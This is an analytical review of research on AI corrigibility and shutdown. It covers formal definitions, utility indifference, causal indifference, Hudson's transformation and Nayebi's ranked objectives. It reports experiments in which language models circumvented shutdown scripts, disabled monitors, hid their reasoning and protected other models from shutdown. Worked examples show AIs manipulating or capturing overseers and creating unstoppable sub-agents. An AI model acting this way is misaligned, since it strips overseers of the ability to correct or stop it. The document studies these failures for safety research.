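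*Corrigibility Transformation* treats changing an agent's goal as equivalent to shutting the agent down and replacing it with a different one. On that view, every software update replaces one assistant with another. But if the new assistant counts as a sub-agent of the old one, the update fails the obedience test, because the new assistant is still running after the request. The obvious way to allow updates is to let the principal say which systems a request covers, and to exempt a successor only if she chose it and can stop it herself. The chatbot's second program would not be exempt, because she neither chose it nor can stop it.

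The case is harder if her commands reach the new assistant only through the old one, perhaps because the old one holds the passwords. If she stops the old one first, the new one carries on with its last instructions and her power falls from 0.45 to 0. She would keep more control by leaving the old assistant on until she has the passwords or has stopped the new one. A definition that covers only the old assistant counts its immediate shutdown as a success, while one that covers both counts it as a failure.

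If there were an exception for such cases, an AI trying to avoid shutdown would claim that its own case was one of them. The rule in Potham and Harms, that an order to shut down overrides the AI's motive to protect itself, works whether or not that claim is true. The old assistant could tell her about the passwords and offer to transfer them, but if she repeated the order it would have to shut down, even if that left her with less control than before.

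## Training objectives compared with the definitions

Obedience requires an AI to shut down with probability one whenever it is asked to. Researchers have proposed several training objectives that might produce such an AI, and Carey and Everitt prove what four of them achieve. Current language models fall short of this standard, though some come close.

### How close present models come

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the 2025 tests in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got round a shutdown script to continue their maths problems.

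*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from a Google DeepMind team, argues that the models that resisted shutdown had conflicting instructions and couldn't tell which took priority. When the team added that complying with shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared, including in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The models also complied every time if they had to shut down only after finishing the task. The team doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, but thinks the set-up has too many confounders to be good evidence of it.

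Palisade also tried stricter wording. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that this lowered resistance but often didn't eliminate it. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, and in 2% when the prompt put shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction". The same paper cautions against reading too much into these results, because Palisade tested a single harmless task and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. Those are good reasons to doubt that models would resist in a catastrophe.

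*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models responded to a shutdown request inserted into recordings of AI agents doing programming work. The 63,000 trials covered 50 tasks from each of three sources, six wordings of the request and ten positions in the recording. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 3.6% on the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the signature check had confirmed that the request was genuine.

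The researchers also ran trials without the signature check, and planted 32 forged requests per model in files and query results that the agents read. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Failed to comply, with check | Failed to comply, no check | Stopped for a forged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
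| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

In the formal definitions, $H$ is the principal's own request, and nobody can forge it. A real system has to decide whether a message came from the principal. When models had no way to check, those that stopped most readily for their operator also tended to stop for an impostor.

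Each percentage in the "with check" column is based on 3,000 trials. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, even 3,000 independent trials would show no failures about 5% of the time. These trials aren't independent, because they come from only 50 tasks. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for shutdown would get a perfect score, so the test measures obedience but not vigilance.

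An AI may also interfere with the shutdown of other systems. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials if the two had a history of good relations. A Google DeepMind team had found that models hardly ever scheme to preserve themselves unless the prompt stresses the importance of their goal, but the Berkeley–Santa Cruz prompts didn't do this. Gemini could make the other model impossible to shut down and still count as obedient, because that model isn't its sub-agent.

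### Utility indifference

Most objectives reward an AI for things it can do only while it is running, so a shutdown request costs it reward. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, compensates it for the loss. Let $R^N$ be the AI's reward for its normal task and $R^S$ its reward after a shutdown request. When a request comes, the AI gets $R^S$ plus

$$f(\pi_1) = \mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H = 1] - \mathbb{E}[R^S \mid H = 0],$$

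where $\pi_1$ is the rule for its first decision, $D_1$. Suppose a chatbot averages 60 minutes of conversation with users who let it continue, and gets 0 for shutting down when asked. The compensation is 60, so it expects to score 60 whether or not a user asks it to stop.

Carey and Everitt set $R^S$ to a penalty of $-k$ if the AI is still running after a request and 0 if it has stopped. They prove in Proposition 16 that, for some $k$, utility indifference produces a weakly shutdown instructable AI, one that obeys the requests people actually make, if four conditions hold:

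1. Any first decision that is best for the normal task, given that the human lets the AI continue, ensures vigilance.
2. Any such decision leaves the AI able to shut down later if the human asks.
3. The human might give either instruction, whatever the AI does.
4. Every policy is cautious.

The first condition assumes most of what people wanted from the method, and the fourth assumes caution outright. Beyond these assumptions, the proof shows that the AI will choose to obey if it still can.

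The second condition fails for the chatbot that sets up a second program with no stop button. Suppose the second program adds 5 minutes to conversations that continue, and keeps running after a shutdown request. The chatbot then averages 65 with users who let it continue. If a user asks it to stop, the chatbot gets $-k$ because the program is still running, plus compensation of $65 + k$, for a total of 65. The compensation cancels the penalty, so raising $k$ makes no difference. The chatbot builds the program because it makes its first decision as if no shutdown request could come.

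Carey and Everitt describe indifference as removing the AI's incentive to control the request, but $\mathbb{E}[R^N \mid H = 1]$ is an average over the users who stay, so the AI can raise it by influencing which users stay. Suppose half of all users would chat for 100 minutes and half for 20. If they all stay, the average is 60. If the chatbot annoys the 20-minute users into leaving, the average rises to 100, and the compensation gives the chatbot 100 for the users who left as well.

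### Causal indifference

Jessica Taylor's causal indifference (2016) forces the request instead of averaging over the people who happen to make it. The AI chooses the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^N \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 1)] + \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[R^S \mid \mathrm{do}(H = 0)].$$

Annoying the 20-minute users no longer raises the chatbot's score, because do($H = 1$) keeps everybody in the conversation. The chatbot now scores $65 - k$ if it builds the second program and 60 if it doesn't, so any penalty $k$ above 5 stops it from building the program.

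Carey and Everitt prove a correspondingly stronger result in Proposition 17. Causal indifference can produce a fully shutdown instructable AI, with a suitable $k$, if some obedient policy exists and the policies that maximise this score for large $k$ ensure vigilance and are cautious. So they derive the AI's obedience, but they still have to assume vigilance and caution.

The penalty $k$ may have to be very large. The proof requires it to exceed $2\eta/p$ for every disobedient policy, where $\eta$ is the most the AI could expect to earn from its normal task and $p$ is the probability that the policy disobeys. If the chatbot can earn at most 60 and some policy disobeys once in a million requests, $k$ must be over 120 million. Training would then have to rely on a huge penalty that is almost never applied.

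### An indifferent AI that manipulates anyway

The assumption that indifference ensures vigilance fails in Carey and Everitt's Example 25. Half of an AI's users want it to run and half want it to stop. A running AI is worth +1 to each user who wants it to run and −3 to each user who wants it to stop. Without manipulation, users ask for what they want. If the AI manipulates them, half of those who want it to stop let it run instead.

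| User | Share | AI doesn't manipulate | AI manipulates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it to run | 1/2 | +1 | +1 |
| Wants it to stop, resists manipulation | 1/4 | 0 (stops) | 0 (stops) |
| Wants it to stop, gives in | 1/4 | 0 (stops) | −3 (runs) |
| Average | | 1/2 | −1/4 |

The AI's normal reward is $S + \gamma D_1$. It gets one point for running and a small bonus $\gamma$ for manipulating the human, whatever the human then asks for. For a chatbot, the manipulation might be flattery that makes some users stay, and the bonus might be the few extra minutes it also gets from the flattery.

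Manipulation raises the AI's reward from 1 to $1 + \gamma$ when the request is fixed at "carry on", and makes no difference when it is fixed at "shut down". Under both indifference methods, the AI therefore manipulates, however small the bonus, and then obeys. The human's expected utility is $\frac12 - \frac34 = -\frac14$, which is worse than shutdown.

(The formulas printed with the example are $H = L \wedge (D_1 \vee \mathcal{E})$ and $U = S(3L - 4)$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is a coin toss. These don't fit the paper's own description or its result of −¼. Both fit if the two logical symbols change places, and so do the 3 and the 4.)

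The AI in this example isn't trying to avoid shutdown. It manipulates her for a tiny benefit elsewhere.

### Learning what the person wants

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning gives the AI a different goal, the human's utility $U$. The AI is initially uncertain what $U$ is and learns about it from the human's behaviour.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an AI's uncertainty about its goal matters more than its good intentions. If an AI treats its goal as settled and gives overrides no credit for correcting its mistakes, then people's power to override it can only get in its way. Suppose the AI expects to achieve 100 units of its goal, but there is a 5% chance that its overseers will step in and leave it with 20. Their power to override it reduces the expected total by $0.05 \times 80 = 4$ units, whether the units are paperclips or cured patients.

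A goal of promoting human welfare doesn't remove this problem. An AI with that goal wouldn't destroy humanity, but it might still capture its overseers, managing them so that they never use the override. Because overseers are few, harming them barely lowers total human welfare. Under simplifying assumptions, Clark concludes that this harm deters the AI only if the overseers' share of the population is at least as large as the share of the goal that capturing them would recover. If capture would recover 1% of the goal and the AI serves 8 billion people, at least 80 million of them would have to be overseers for the harm to deter it.

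Clark claims only that the AI has an incentive, not that it will act on it, and accepts that it is contested whether AI systems hold settled goals. The argument also has an exception for an AI that is uncertain about its goal. If its beliefs are well calibrated and people are rational enough, it prefers to defer to them because an override gives it information about that goal.

Value learning aims for this exception, and Carey and Everitt prove in Proposition 18 that it leads to shutdown alignment (the AI stops when it should, whether or not anyone asks) if:

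1. the AI can work out the human's values from what it observes;
2. its decision determines whether it shuts down;
3. she never asks for shutdown when it would be better to continue;
4. the AI knows everything she can see, apart perhaps from her values.

Proposition 18 requires the AI to know the human's values. This is hard to combine with Theorem 10, which Carey and Everitt use to explain how value learning could also make an AI follow instructions, because that theorem requires the AI to be uncertain about those values. An AI that already knows them learns nothing about them from the human's request and has no need to wait for it. Carey and Everitt say that the assumptions of both results hold only in restricted circumstances.

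People who make mistakes cause trouble as well. Suppose an AI is 95% sure that a user is better off if it continues, and it knows that she presses the wrong button 10% of the time. If she asks it to stop, the probability that she really is better off without it rises only to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32.$$

If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the AI carries on. This is the right decision if the 95% was sound, but her request can't correct a bad initial estimate.

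Example 26 is a worse case of a bad starting estimate. A human has a preference of 0, 1 or 2, each equally likely. 0 means she wants the AI to shut down, and 1 and 2 are tasks she might want done. If the AI runs, she gets +1 for the right task and −1 for the wrong one, plus a bonus $b$ if the AI manipulated her. A manipulated person reports the wrong number, and her type determines the error. One type adds 1 to her preference and another adds 2, with the count returning to 0 after 2. An AI that knows her type can work out her preference from her report, do what she wants and get her the bonus too.

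Suppose the AI thinks she adds 1, but in fact she adds 2:

| Her preference | What she reports | What the AI does | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shut down) | 2 | task 1 | $-1 + b$ |
| 1 | 0 (shut down) | task 2 | $-1 + b$ |
| 2 | 1 | shuts down | 0 |

Her expected utility is $-\frac23(1 - b)$. It would have been $\frac23(1 + b)$ if the AI had been right about her. If the AI doesn't manipulate her and does what she asks, she gets $\frac23$ whichever type she is, and the AI doesn't need to know how manipulation would affect her.

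Carey and Everitt report −⅔ for the AI with the wrong prior, which is what the formula gives when the bonus is negligible. (The payoff printed in their figure sets $b = 1$, which would give 0.) When the bonus is small, the AI must also be very sure of her type before manipulation looks better than honest service. With $b = 0.1$, it must be more than 95% sure, and if it is wrong, she gets −0.6. The harm therefore comes from an AI that is both confident and mistaken, which Clark excludes by requiring calibrated beliefs.

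### Constrained optimisation

Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that turns the definition into constraints. The AI maximises whatever reward $R$ its developers choose, but only among policies that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. Proposition 19, whose proof is immediate, is that the resulting policy is shutdown instructable if any policy meets the constraints.

The original chatbot has eight policies. Four of them stop when asked, but one of those four, the chatbot that manipulates and obeys, fails vigilance. The remaining three are the honest, obedient chatbot and two that always shut down. If $R$ is 1 for each conversation that continues, the honest chatbot scores ½ and the other two score 0, so the algorithm picks the honest one. A chatbot that ignored every request would score 1, but the constraints exclude it.

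The algorithm also avoids the harm in Example 25, but the AI may still manipulate people. Without manipulation, the AI can run for the people who want it and earn ½. If it manipulates, it can no longer tell which of the people who say "carry on" mean it, so the vigilance constraint forces it to shut down for everybody. It still gets the bonus $\gamma$ for manipulating, so if $\gamma$ is more than ½, it manipulates everyone and then shuts down. The human gets 0, which is enough for the AI to count as beneficial.

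The circularity objection applies here, because a bad estimate of the human's utility can undo the guarantee. Suppose the developers in Example 25 believed that everyone was better off with the AI running. By their estimate, nobody would need to ask for shutdown, so manipulation would pass the vigilance test. The AI would manipulate to get its bonus, and the human's true expected utility would be −¼ again.

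### Rewarding each action as if the AI had refused updates

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Rubi Hudson proposes a way to rewrite an AI's goal so that the AI accepts updates, without needing to know anyone's utility function. A goal here is a reward function and a discount rate for future rewards. People send updates, including shutdown, through designated channels.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the possibility of such updates makes no difference to which actions are best. More exactly, take any set of future states and suppose that in those states the AI would keep its goal despite any update sent through a designated channel. Let $P$ describe how the world really changes in response to the AI's actions, and let $P_C$ describe how it would change under this supposition. The goal is corrigible if, for every starting state $s$ and every such set,

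$$\{\text{optimal actions in } s \text{ under } P\} = \{\text{optimal actions in } s \text{ under } P_C\}.$$

If an AI takes a detour to disable its stop button, but wouldn't take it if updates couldn't affect its goal, then its goal isn't corrigible.

This definition doesn't amount to obedience. Consider a goal that pays an AI one point for each update it refuses and gives no weight to the future. Refusing is best under $P$ and under $P_C$, so the goal is corrigible by this definition, although the AI never accepts a correction. The transformation itself rules this out. It has three steps:

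1. Let the AI refuse updates at no cost. Every action $a$ now has two versions, $a_0$ (refuse) and $a_1$ (accept).
2. Reward each action immediately, according to how well the original goal would do if the AI took that action and refused updates. Give no weight to later rewards.
3. Add a bonus $\delta > 0$ for accepting.

The new reward is therefore

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot [i = 1],$$

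where $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is the total discounted reward the AI could expect under the original goal $G$, and $[i = 1]$ is 1 if it accepts and 0 if it refuses.

Imagine an AI that earns 32 points for reaching a target, with a discount of 5% per step. The direct route takes 6 steps but crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request 90% of the time. A detour of 10 steps in total includes a button that disables the tile. With $\delta = 8$, the values are:

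| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 2.4 | 31.5 |
| Detour to the button, refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Detour to the button, accept | 19.2 | 27.2 |

Under the original goal, the AI does better by refusing correction. If a developer simply forbids refusal, the AI takes the detour. Under the transformed goal, the detour only wastes time, because the reward is calculated as if the AI could refuse without penalty. The bonus then makes accepting correction the better choice.

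Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal places no value on which goal the AI has. The AI also performs as well as it would have with the original goal until somebody sends an update, provided that the world responds to its actions in the same way whichever goal it has. But if the AI could disable the button without doing worse by its goal, it would have no reason not to, so developers have to make sure that interfering with the channel makes it do worse.

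Hudson makes two changes to cover agents that the AI creates. The AI can also refuse updates on behalf of those agents, so it has no reason to prefer agents that can't be corrected. It also receives a penalty for creating an agent that isn't corrigible or that would itself create such agents, and the penalty is larger than anything it could gain by doing so. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson leaves the general definition to others and suggests that, for now, the list could cover training a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The chatbot that starts a second program on a rented server might not be taking any action on that list.

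The transformation addresses only obedience, so vigilance and caution depend on the original goal. This can go wrong, as in Example 25, where manipulation is worth $1 + \gamma$ and honesty is worth 1 when judged as if the AI had refused updates. The transformed AI therefore manipulates the human, accepts her request when it comes, and leaves her with −¼, as the indifferent AIs did. It also plans as if no shutdown will happen, so an AI running an electricity network would have no reason to prepare a safe handover unless its original goal gave it one.

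Three experiments test the idea. The first uses a small grid world like the one above, with two shutdown tiles, only one of which is a designated channel. In 64 training runs with both tiles active, the request arrived only 90% of the time, and the transformed agent accepted shutdown through the designated channel 89% of the time. A standard agent accepted in 6% of runs. An agent with no option to refuse never accepted a shutdown, and in 62.5% of runs it pressed the button that blocked the designated requests.

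In the second experiment, agents collected fruit. Picking certain unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made the agent collect only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted about 98% of the updates and the standard agent about 5%. An agent given a large reward for accepting updates accepted 96% there, but only 74% where fruit was scarce, compared with 95% for the transformed agent. The agent that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid the supervised fruit.

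The third experiment used three language models and coding problems that nobody could solve without cheating. A prompt told the models to cheat and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it noticed. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. Giving them the transformed goal in a prompt reduced this to 1%, and reduced attempts to disguise their reasoning from 17% to almost none. They still cheated about as often, and the monitor caught them almost every time.

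The language-model result is weaker evidence than it appears from the numbers. The new prompt told the models to "act as though you will disable the monitor" but not to actually disable it, so a model could score well just by following that instruction. Hudson expects training on the transformed reward to make the behaviour more robust, but hasn't yet tested this on a language model.

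## Nayebi's ranked objectives and their proof of corrigibility

Nayebi gives the AI separate objectives for honesty and side effects, which Hudson's transformation leaves to the AI's original goal. The AI's five objectives are, in order of importance, to defer to people, keep its off switch usable, tell the truth, limit its impact and do its task. Nayebi proves that, in a simple game, an AI that maximises a weighted total of these objectives waits for permission before it acts.

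Nayebi released the framework in July 2025 and revised it that November, and it appeared in workshop proceedings in February 2026. In the revised abstract, Nayebi calls it the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. Earlier proofs addressed corrigibility outside that game. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) constructed a safety layer for arbitrarily advanced agents and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes. Hostile universes may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

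### The case against a single reward

Nayebi condenses the 2015 criteria into five. A corrigible AI shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the shutdown button, doesn't press it itself, creates only sub-agents that respect shutdown, and otherwise pursues its task. This list leaves out the 2015 requirement to repair broken safety measures.

Proposition 1 says that no single reward can meet all five criteria across a certain class of environments. The agent gets one number at each step and maximises the discounted total. Its environment contains:

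- a shutdown action, after which the reward is 0 forever;
- a "rewire" action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any reward the agent could otherwise get;
- catastrophic states, which people consider terrible but which give the agent a positive reward.

The proof is short. If continuing to operate has any value, the agent won't shut down. If it can rewire its reward, it does, because no other action yields as much reward. If the only way to reach a very valuable state is through a catastrophe, it takes that route.

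The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. It treats shutdown as worth exactly 0, even just after somebody has asked for it, so it excludes any reward for stopping on request. It also assumes that the agent values the rewired reward as much as the original one. An agent that judged rewiring by its present goal might see no point in it.

### The game and the five objectives

Nayebi adapts the game that Garber and colleagues used to study the file-deleting assistant. The assistant and the human each observe part of the situation. The assistant sends a message and then either disables the switch and acts, waits for her decision, or shuts itself down. If it waits, she either lets it act or turns it off. The outcome is worth $u_a$ if the action goes ahead and $u_o$ if it doesn't, and both values lie between $-B$ and $B$.

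The assistant maximises $\alpha_1U_1 + \alpha_2U_2 + \alpha_3U_3 + \alpha_4U_4 + \alpha_5U_5$, where the weights are positive and decrease from first to last:

- $U_1$, deference: +1 if the assistant waits, −1 if it acts or shuts itself down.
- $U_2$, switch access: minus the change in the probability that the switch works, compared with doing nothing.
- $U_3$, truthfulness: +1 if every sentence it sends is true, −1 otherwise. An empty message counts as true.
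- $U_4$, low impact: minus the average change in a list of side measures, again compared with doing nothing. Each measure runs from 0 to 1 and might record, for example, whether the power supply still works.
- $U_5$, the task: $u_a$ or $u_o$, depending on what happened.

Under Theorem 1, the best policy always waits, leaves the switch as it was, tells only the truth, has no measured impact, and does its task as well as those constraints allow. The theorem requires the weights to meet three conditions. The middle column below shows whether they hold for $B = 1$, an impact of size $c = 0.5$ and weights of 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1.

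| Condition | Example | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \frac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$ | 10 > 9.5 | $\Delta_1 = 2\alpha_1 - 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5 = 1$ |
| $\alpha_3 > \frac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$ | 6 > 3.5 | $\Delta_2 = 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5 = 5$ |
| $\alpha_4 > 2B\alpha_5/c$ | 5 > 4 | $\Delta_3 = c\,\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5 = 0.5$ |

The first margin shows how the proof works. An assistant that waits instead of acting gains 20 points on deference and loses at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task, so it gains at least 1 point overall. The proof treats lies and impact the same way.

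For the proof to work, $c$ must be the size of the mildest nonzero impact. Nayebi calls its negative, $c_{\min}$, the "smallest negative value" of the impact score, which is easy to misread as the worst impact. If an impact of 0.1 were possible, it would lower the assistant's score by only 0.5 points while the task might add 2, so the assistant would accept the impact. The 2026 version suggests either rounding very mild impacts up to a minimum size or ignoring those below a threshold.

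The weighted total is a single number, so it may seem to contradict Proposition 1. Nayebi replies that the gaps between the weights put the safety objectives strictly above the task, but the gaps don't by themselves answer the rewiring argument. With the example weights, the assistant can earn at most 17 points per step, so a rewired reward would be worth more than 34 per step. If each step counts for 90% of the one before, an assistant that never rewires earns at most 170 in total. One that rewires immediately earns over 276, even if it gets the worst possible score, −30, on the first step. Theorem 1 avoids the impossibility result because its game has no rewiring action and directly rewards the assistant for waiting.

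### Whether the switch works

In the 2025 version, the objective for switch access, $U_2$, has no effect. Nayebi defines the "off" states as all those that result when the assistant shuts itself down, or when it waits and is told to stop. The switch counts as working if waiting and being told to stop leads to an "off" state, which is always true by definition. If somebody had cut the wires and the assistant kept running after being told to stop, the resulting state would still count as "off". The probability that the switch works is therefore always 1, and $U_2$ is always 0.

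Theorem 1 still holds despite this mistake, because its proof doesn't rely on the definition. The proof is that the assistant waits, and that waiting doesn't disable a switch. However, the conclusion that $U_2 = 0$ implies nothing about the switch.

The version published in 2026 corrects the definition. Each state now records whether the assistant is on or off, and the switch counts as working only if telling the assistant to stop turns it off. A switch with cut wires therefore now counts as broken. But the theorem needs two further assumptions under this definition.

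One assumption is that the off switch works to begin with. If it is already broken, the assistant loses nothing by leaving it broken. The assistant can then wait for the human's decision, be told to stop, and carry on anyway. Theorem 1 proves that the human gets to decide, but Carey and Everitt's obedience condition also requires the human's decision to take effect.

The other assumption is that waiting leaves $U_2$ at zero. Suppose she approves electrical work that happens to cut power to the switch. The assistant can then lose up to 8 points on switch access even though it waited. Allowing for that loss turns the guaranteed 1-point advantage of waiting into a deficit of 7. Raising the top weight from 10 to 14 restores the advantage, since $28 - 27 = 1$, but the work she approved would still disable the switch. The proof therefore has to assume that approved tasks don't affect the switch,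 or the assistant needs a rule against proposing tasks that do.

The corrected objective also discourages repairs, because it penalises any change in the probability that the switch works. The assistant loses as many points for mending a broken switch as for breaking a working one. Nayebi wanted to stop the assistant from accumulating more ways to be shut down, and describes the objective as preserving access to the switch instead of maximising it. The assistant can still truthfully report a fault, which is the minimum the 2015 criteria require.

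A similar problem affects changes to the assistant's goals. In the 2026 version, one side measure records whether the assistant's objectives and weights are unchanged, to discourage the assistant from altering them or getting somebody else to. If the assistant points out a flaw in its objectives and its overseer then corrects them, the correction counts as an impact.

### True messages that mislead

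Nayebi (2025) acknowledges that a truthful message can omit crucial information. In the proof, when several truthful messages have equally little impact, the assistant sends the one expected to produce the best task score, given how the human will respond.

Take Garber and colleagues' user with version 2.0 of her operating system, who lets the assistant's code run unless she hears otherwise. This time the code is old, and running it is worth −1 to her. Suppose the developers made a mistake and gave the assistant a task score of 1 whenever the code runs and 0 when it doesn't. With the example weights, and no measured impact, its total is:

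| Message | Her decision | Assistant's total |
|---|---|---|
| None | lets it run | 10 + 6 + 1 = 17 |
| "This code is old" | stops it | 10 + 6 + 0 = 16 |

The assistant says nothing. It has deferred to her and told no lies, but it has also decided what she would choose. If its task score matched her real payoffs, it would have a reason to tell her, but corrigibility is meant for cases where the two don't match.

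Nayebi answers in the 2026 version that the low-impact objective blocks truthful but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. In the example, it could do this if the deletion has a measured impact of 0.5, because silence then scores only 14.5 and the assistant tells her that the code is old. But when the code is new and running it would be worth +5 to her, the assistant still scores 14.5 if she approves and 16 if she refuses, so it has a reason to look for true facts that will discourage her from approving.

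Theorem 1's claim of zero impact therefore assumes that there is always a truthful message that leads to an outcome with no impact. If the human has decided to delete the files whatever the assistant says, no such message exists. When a decision changes none of the side measures, the low-impact objective does not affect which facts the assistant leaves out.

### Where the benefit comes from

Nayebi proves in Proposition 2 that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, using two small cases. In the first, the action is always worth −2, stopping is worth −1, and the overseer approves everything. The assistant waits for her permission and tells the truth, but she ends up with −2. In the second, the action is always worth slightly more than 0, and the assistant disables the switch and acts without asking, so the overseer benefits but has no control.

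Proposition 3 adds vigilance and caution as assumptions, so that Carey and Everitt's Proposition 6 applies and the overseer's expected utility is at least 0. The parts of shutdown instructability have this status:

| Part of shutdown instructability | Status in Nayebi's framework |
|---|---|
| The assistant lets her decide | proved in Theorem 1 |
| A request to stop takes effect | true by definition in 2025, an assumption in 2026 |
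| Vigilance | assumed |
| Caution | assumed |

Carey and Everitt require the AI to ensure that the overseer is vigilant, whereas Nayebi assumes that she is. The AI's truthfulness should help her be vigilant, but Nayebi doesn't prove that it helps enough. A developer also can't tell whether a particular overseer is vigilant without knowing her true payoffs, so Nayebi's objection to Carey and Everitt applies here too.

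The part that Theorem 1 does prove holds however information is divided between the assistant and the human, even if the human makes mistakes. This improves on the original game, where giving people more information could make the assistant less willing to wait. But the assistant has to ask permission for everything it does, so if a fire starts while nobody is available to answer, it keeps waiting.

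### Objectives that the AI has learned imperfectly

A developer would have to train the assistant on estimates of the five objectives. Theorem 2 allows for two kinds of error. The learned total may differ from the true one by up to $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, and the assistant's policy may fall short of the best possible true total by up to $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$. The probability that the assistant acts without permission, shuts itself down, lies or has a measurable impact is then at most

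$$C\varepsilon, \qquad C = \frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}, \qquad \varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}.$$

With the example weights, $C = 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2$. If both errors are 0.002, the combined error is 0.01 and the probability of failure is at most 3.2%. If the task is worth 0.5 on average when nothing goes wrong, the human can expect at least $0.5 - 1.5 \times 0.032 = 0.452$. Once the combined error exceeds about 0.31, the bound is above 100% and no longer limits the probability of failure.

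An error of 0.002 is tiny for a total that can range from −30 to 17. This limit applies to the error in every possible situation, whereas the abstract describes the objectives as learned "to mean-squared error $\varepsilon$", which is a much weaker condition. An estimate can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in one rare situation, such as the first time somebody tries to shut the system down during an emergency. Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't help, because it would also multiply the errors in the total by ten.

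In 2025, Nayebi called the framework "implementable" and suggested ways to estimate each objective in a language model, such as using the probability the model assigns to stopping as a measure of deference. In the 2026 version, Nayebi says the results aren't a ready-to-use solution for current language models and leaves methods for learning the objectives to future work.

### Many rounds and copies

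Theorem 3 extends the game to many rounds, in which the assistant can also create sub-agents. Each sub-agent must shut down on request, leave the switch alone and create only sub-agents that do the same. The theorem ensures this by stipulating that the action that creates a sub-agent gives it the same five objectives. The result covers the delegating chatbot's second program only if the developers recognised starting it as creating a sub-agent. The assistant would still have to ask before starting it, so the protection depends on whether the overseer understands what she is approving.

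The assistant must also care very little about the future. Otherwise it might give up points for deference now to gain more points later. If $\gamma$ is how much the next round counts relative to this one, each safety margin has to exceed

$$\varepsilon_0 = \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5\right).$$

The example weights add up to 30 and the smallest margin is 0.5, so $\gamma$ has to be below 1/121, which means the next round must count for less than 1% as much as the present one. Better weights help, but Nayebi's calculation shows that $\gamma$ can't exceed one third, even with the most favourable value of $c$. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests capping rewards. Capping the total doesn't solve the problem when $\gamma$ is one half or more, because the cap also limits the safety margin, so future rewards can always add up to at least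 as much as the margin.

The bound on failure also weakens quickly as rounds are added. An assistant that barely values later rounds loses almost nothing by misbehaving in them, so its policy can be nearly optimal overall and still be unsafe in round three. With the example weights and $\gamma = 0.005$, the bound over three rounds is about 269,000 times the combined error. For the bound to keep failures below 3.2%, the combined error must be about one ten-millionth. If there are no errors, the assistant never fails.

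The theorem makes two further claims, which turn out to guarantee very little:

- **Gradual loss of control.** A meter $L$ runs from 0 to 1 and rises as people lose control. If the assistant never fails, the probability that $L$ exceeds some level $\lambda$ within $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. For a level of 0.9 and ten rounds, this is 96%, so the theorem allows people to lose nearly all control almost every time.
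- **Net benefit.** The lower bound on benefit contains the term $g - B$, where $g$ is the lowest expected task utility in any round without a failure. Since $B$ is the most the task can ever be worth, this term is never positive. The bound guarantees a benefit only if every round is as good as possible and there is no error whatsoever.

The second problem looks fixable. The proof compares the assistant with a shutdown worth the full $B$ in every round, although shutting down would rarely be worth that much. The proof would probably give a more useful result if it compared each round with what shutting down would actually have been worth, as Carey and Everitt do.

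### Checking an agent that somebody has modified

Developers could build the five objectives into an assistant and its copies, but an attacker might overwrite those objectives. Nayebi therefore asks whether anyone could examine a modified agent and determine whether it will ever violate corrigibility. According to Proposition 4, no method can do this for every agent and environment.

The proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever finishes running. Alan Turing showed that no program can answer this correctly in every case. For any program, one can build an agent that does nothing while the program runs and disables its own off switch if the program finishes. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent will misbehave could solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist. Nayebi extends the argument to checkers that get help from existing oversight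 methods, such as having AIs debate each other.

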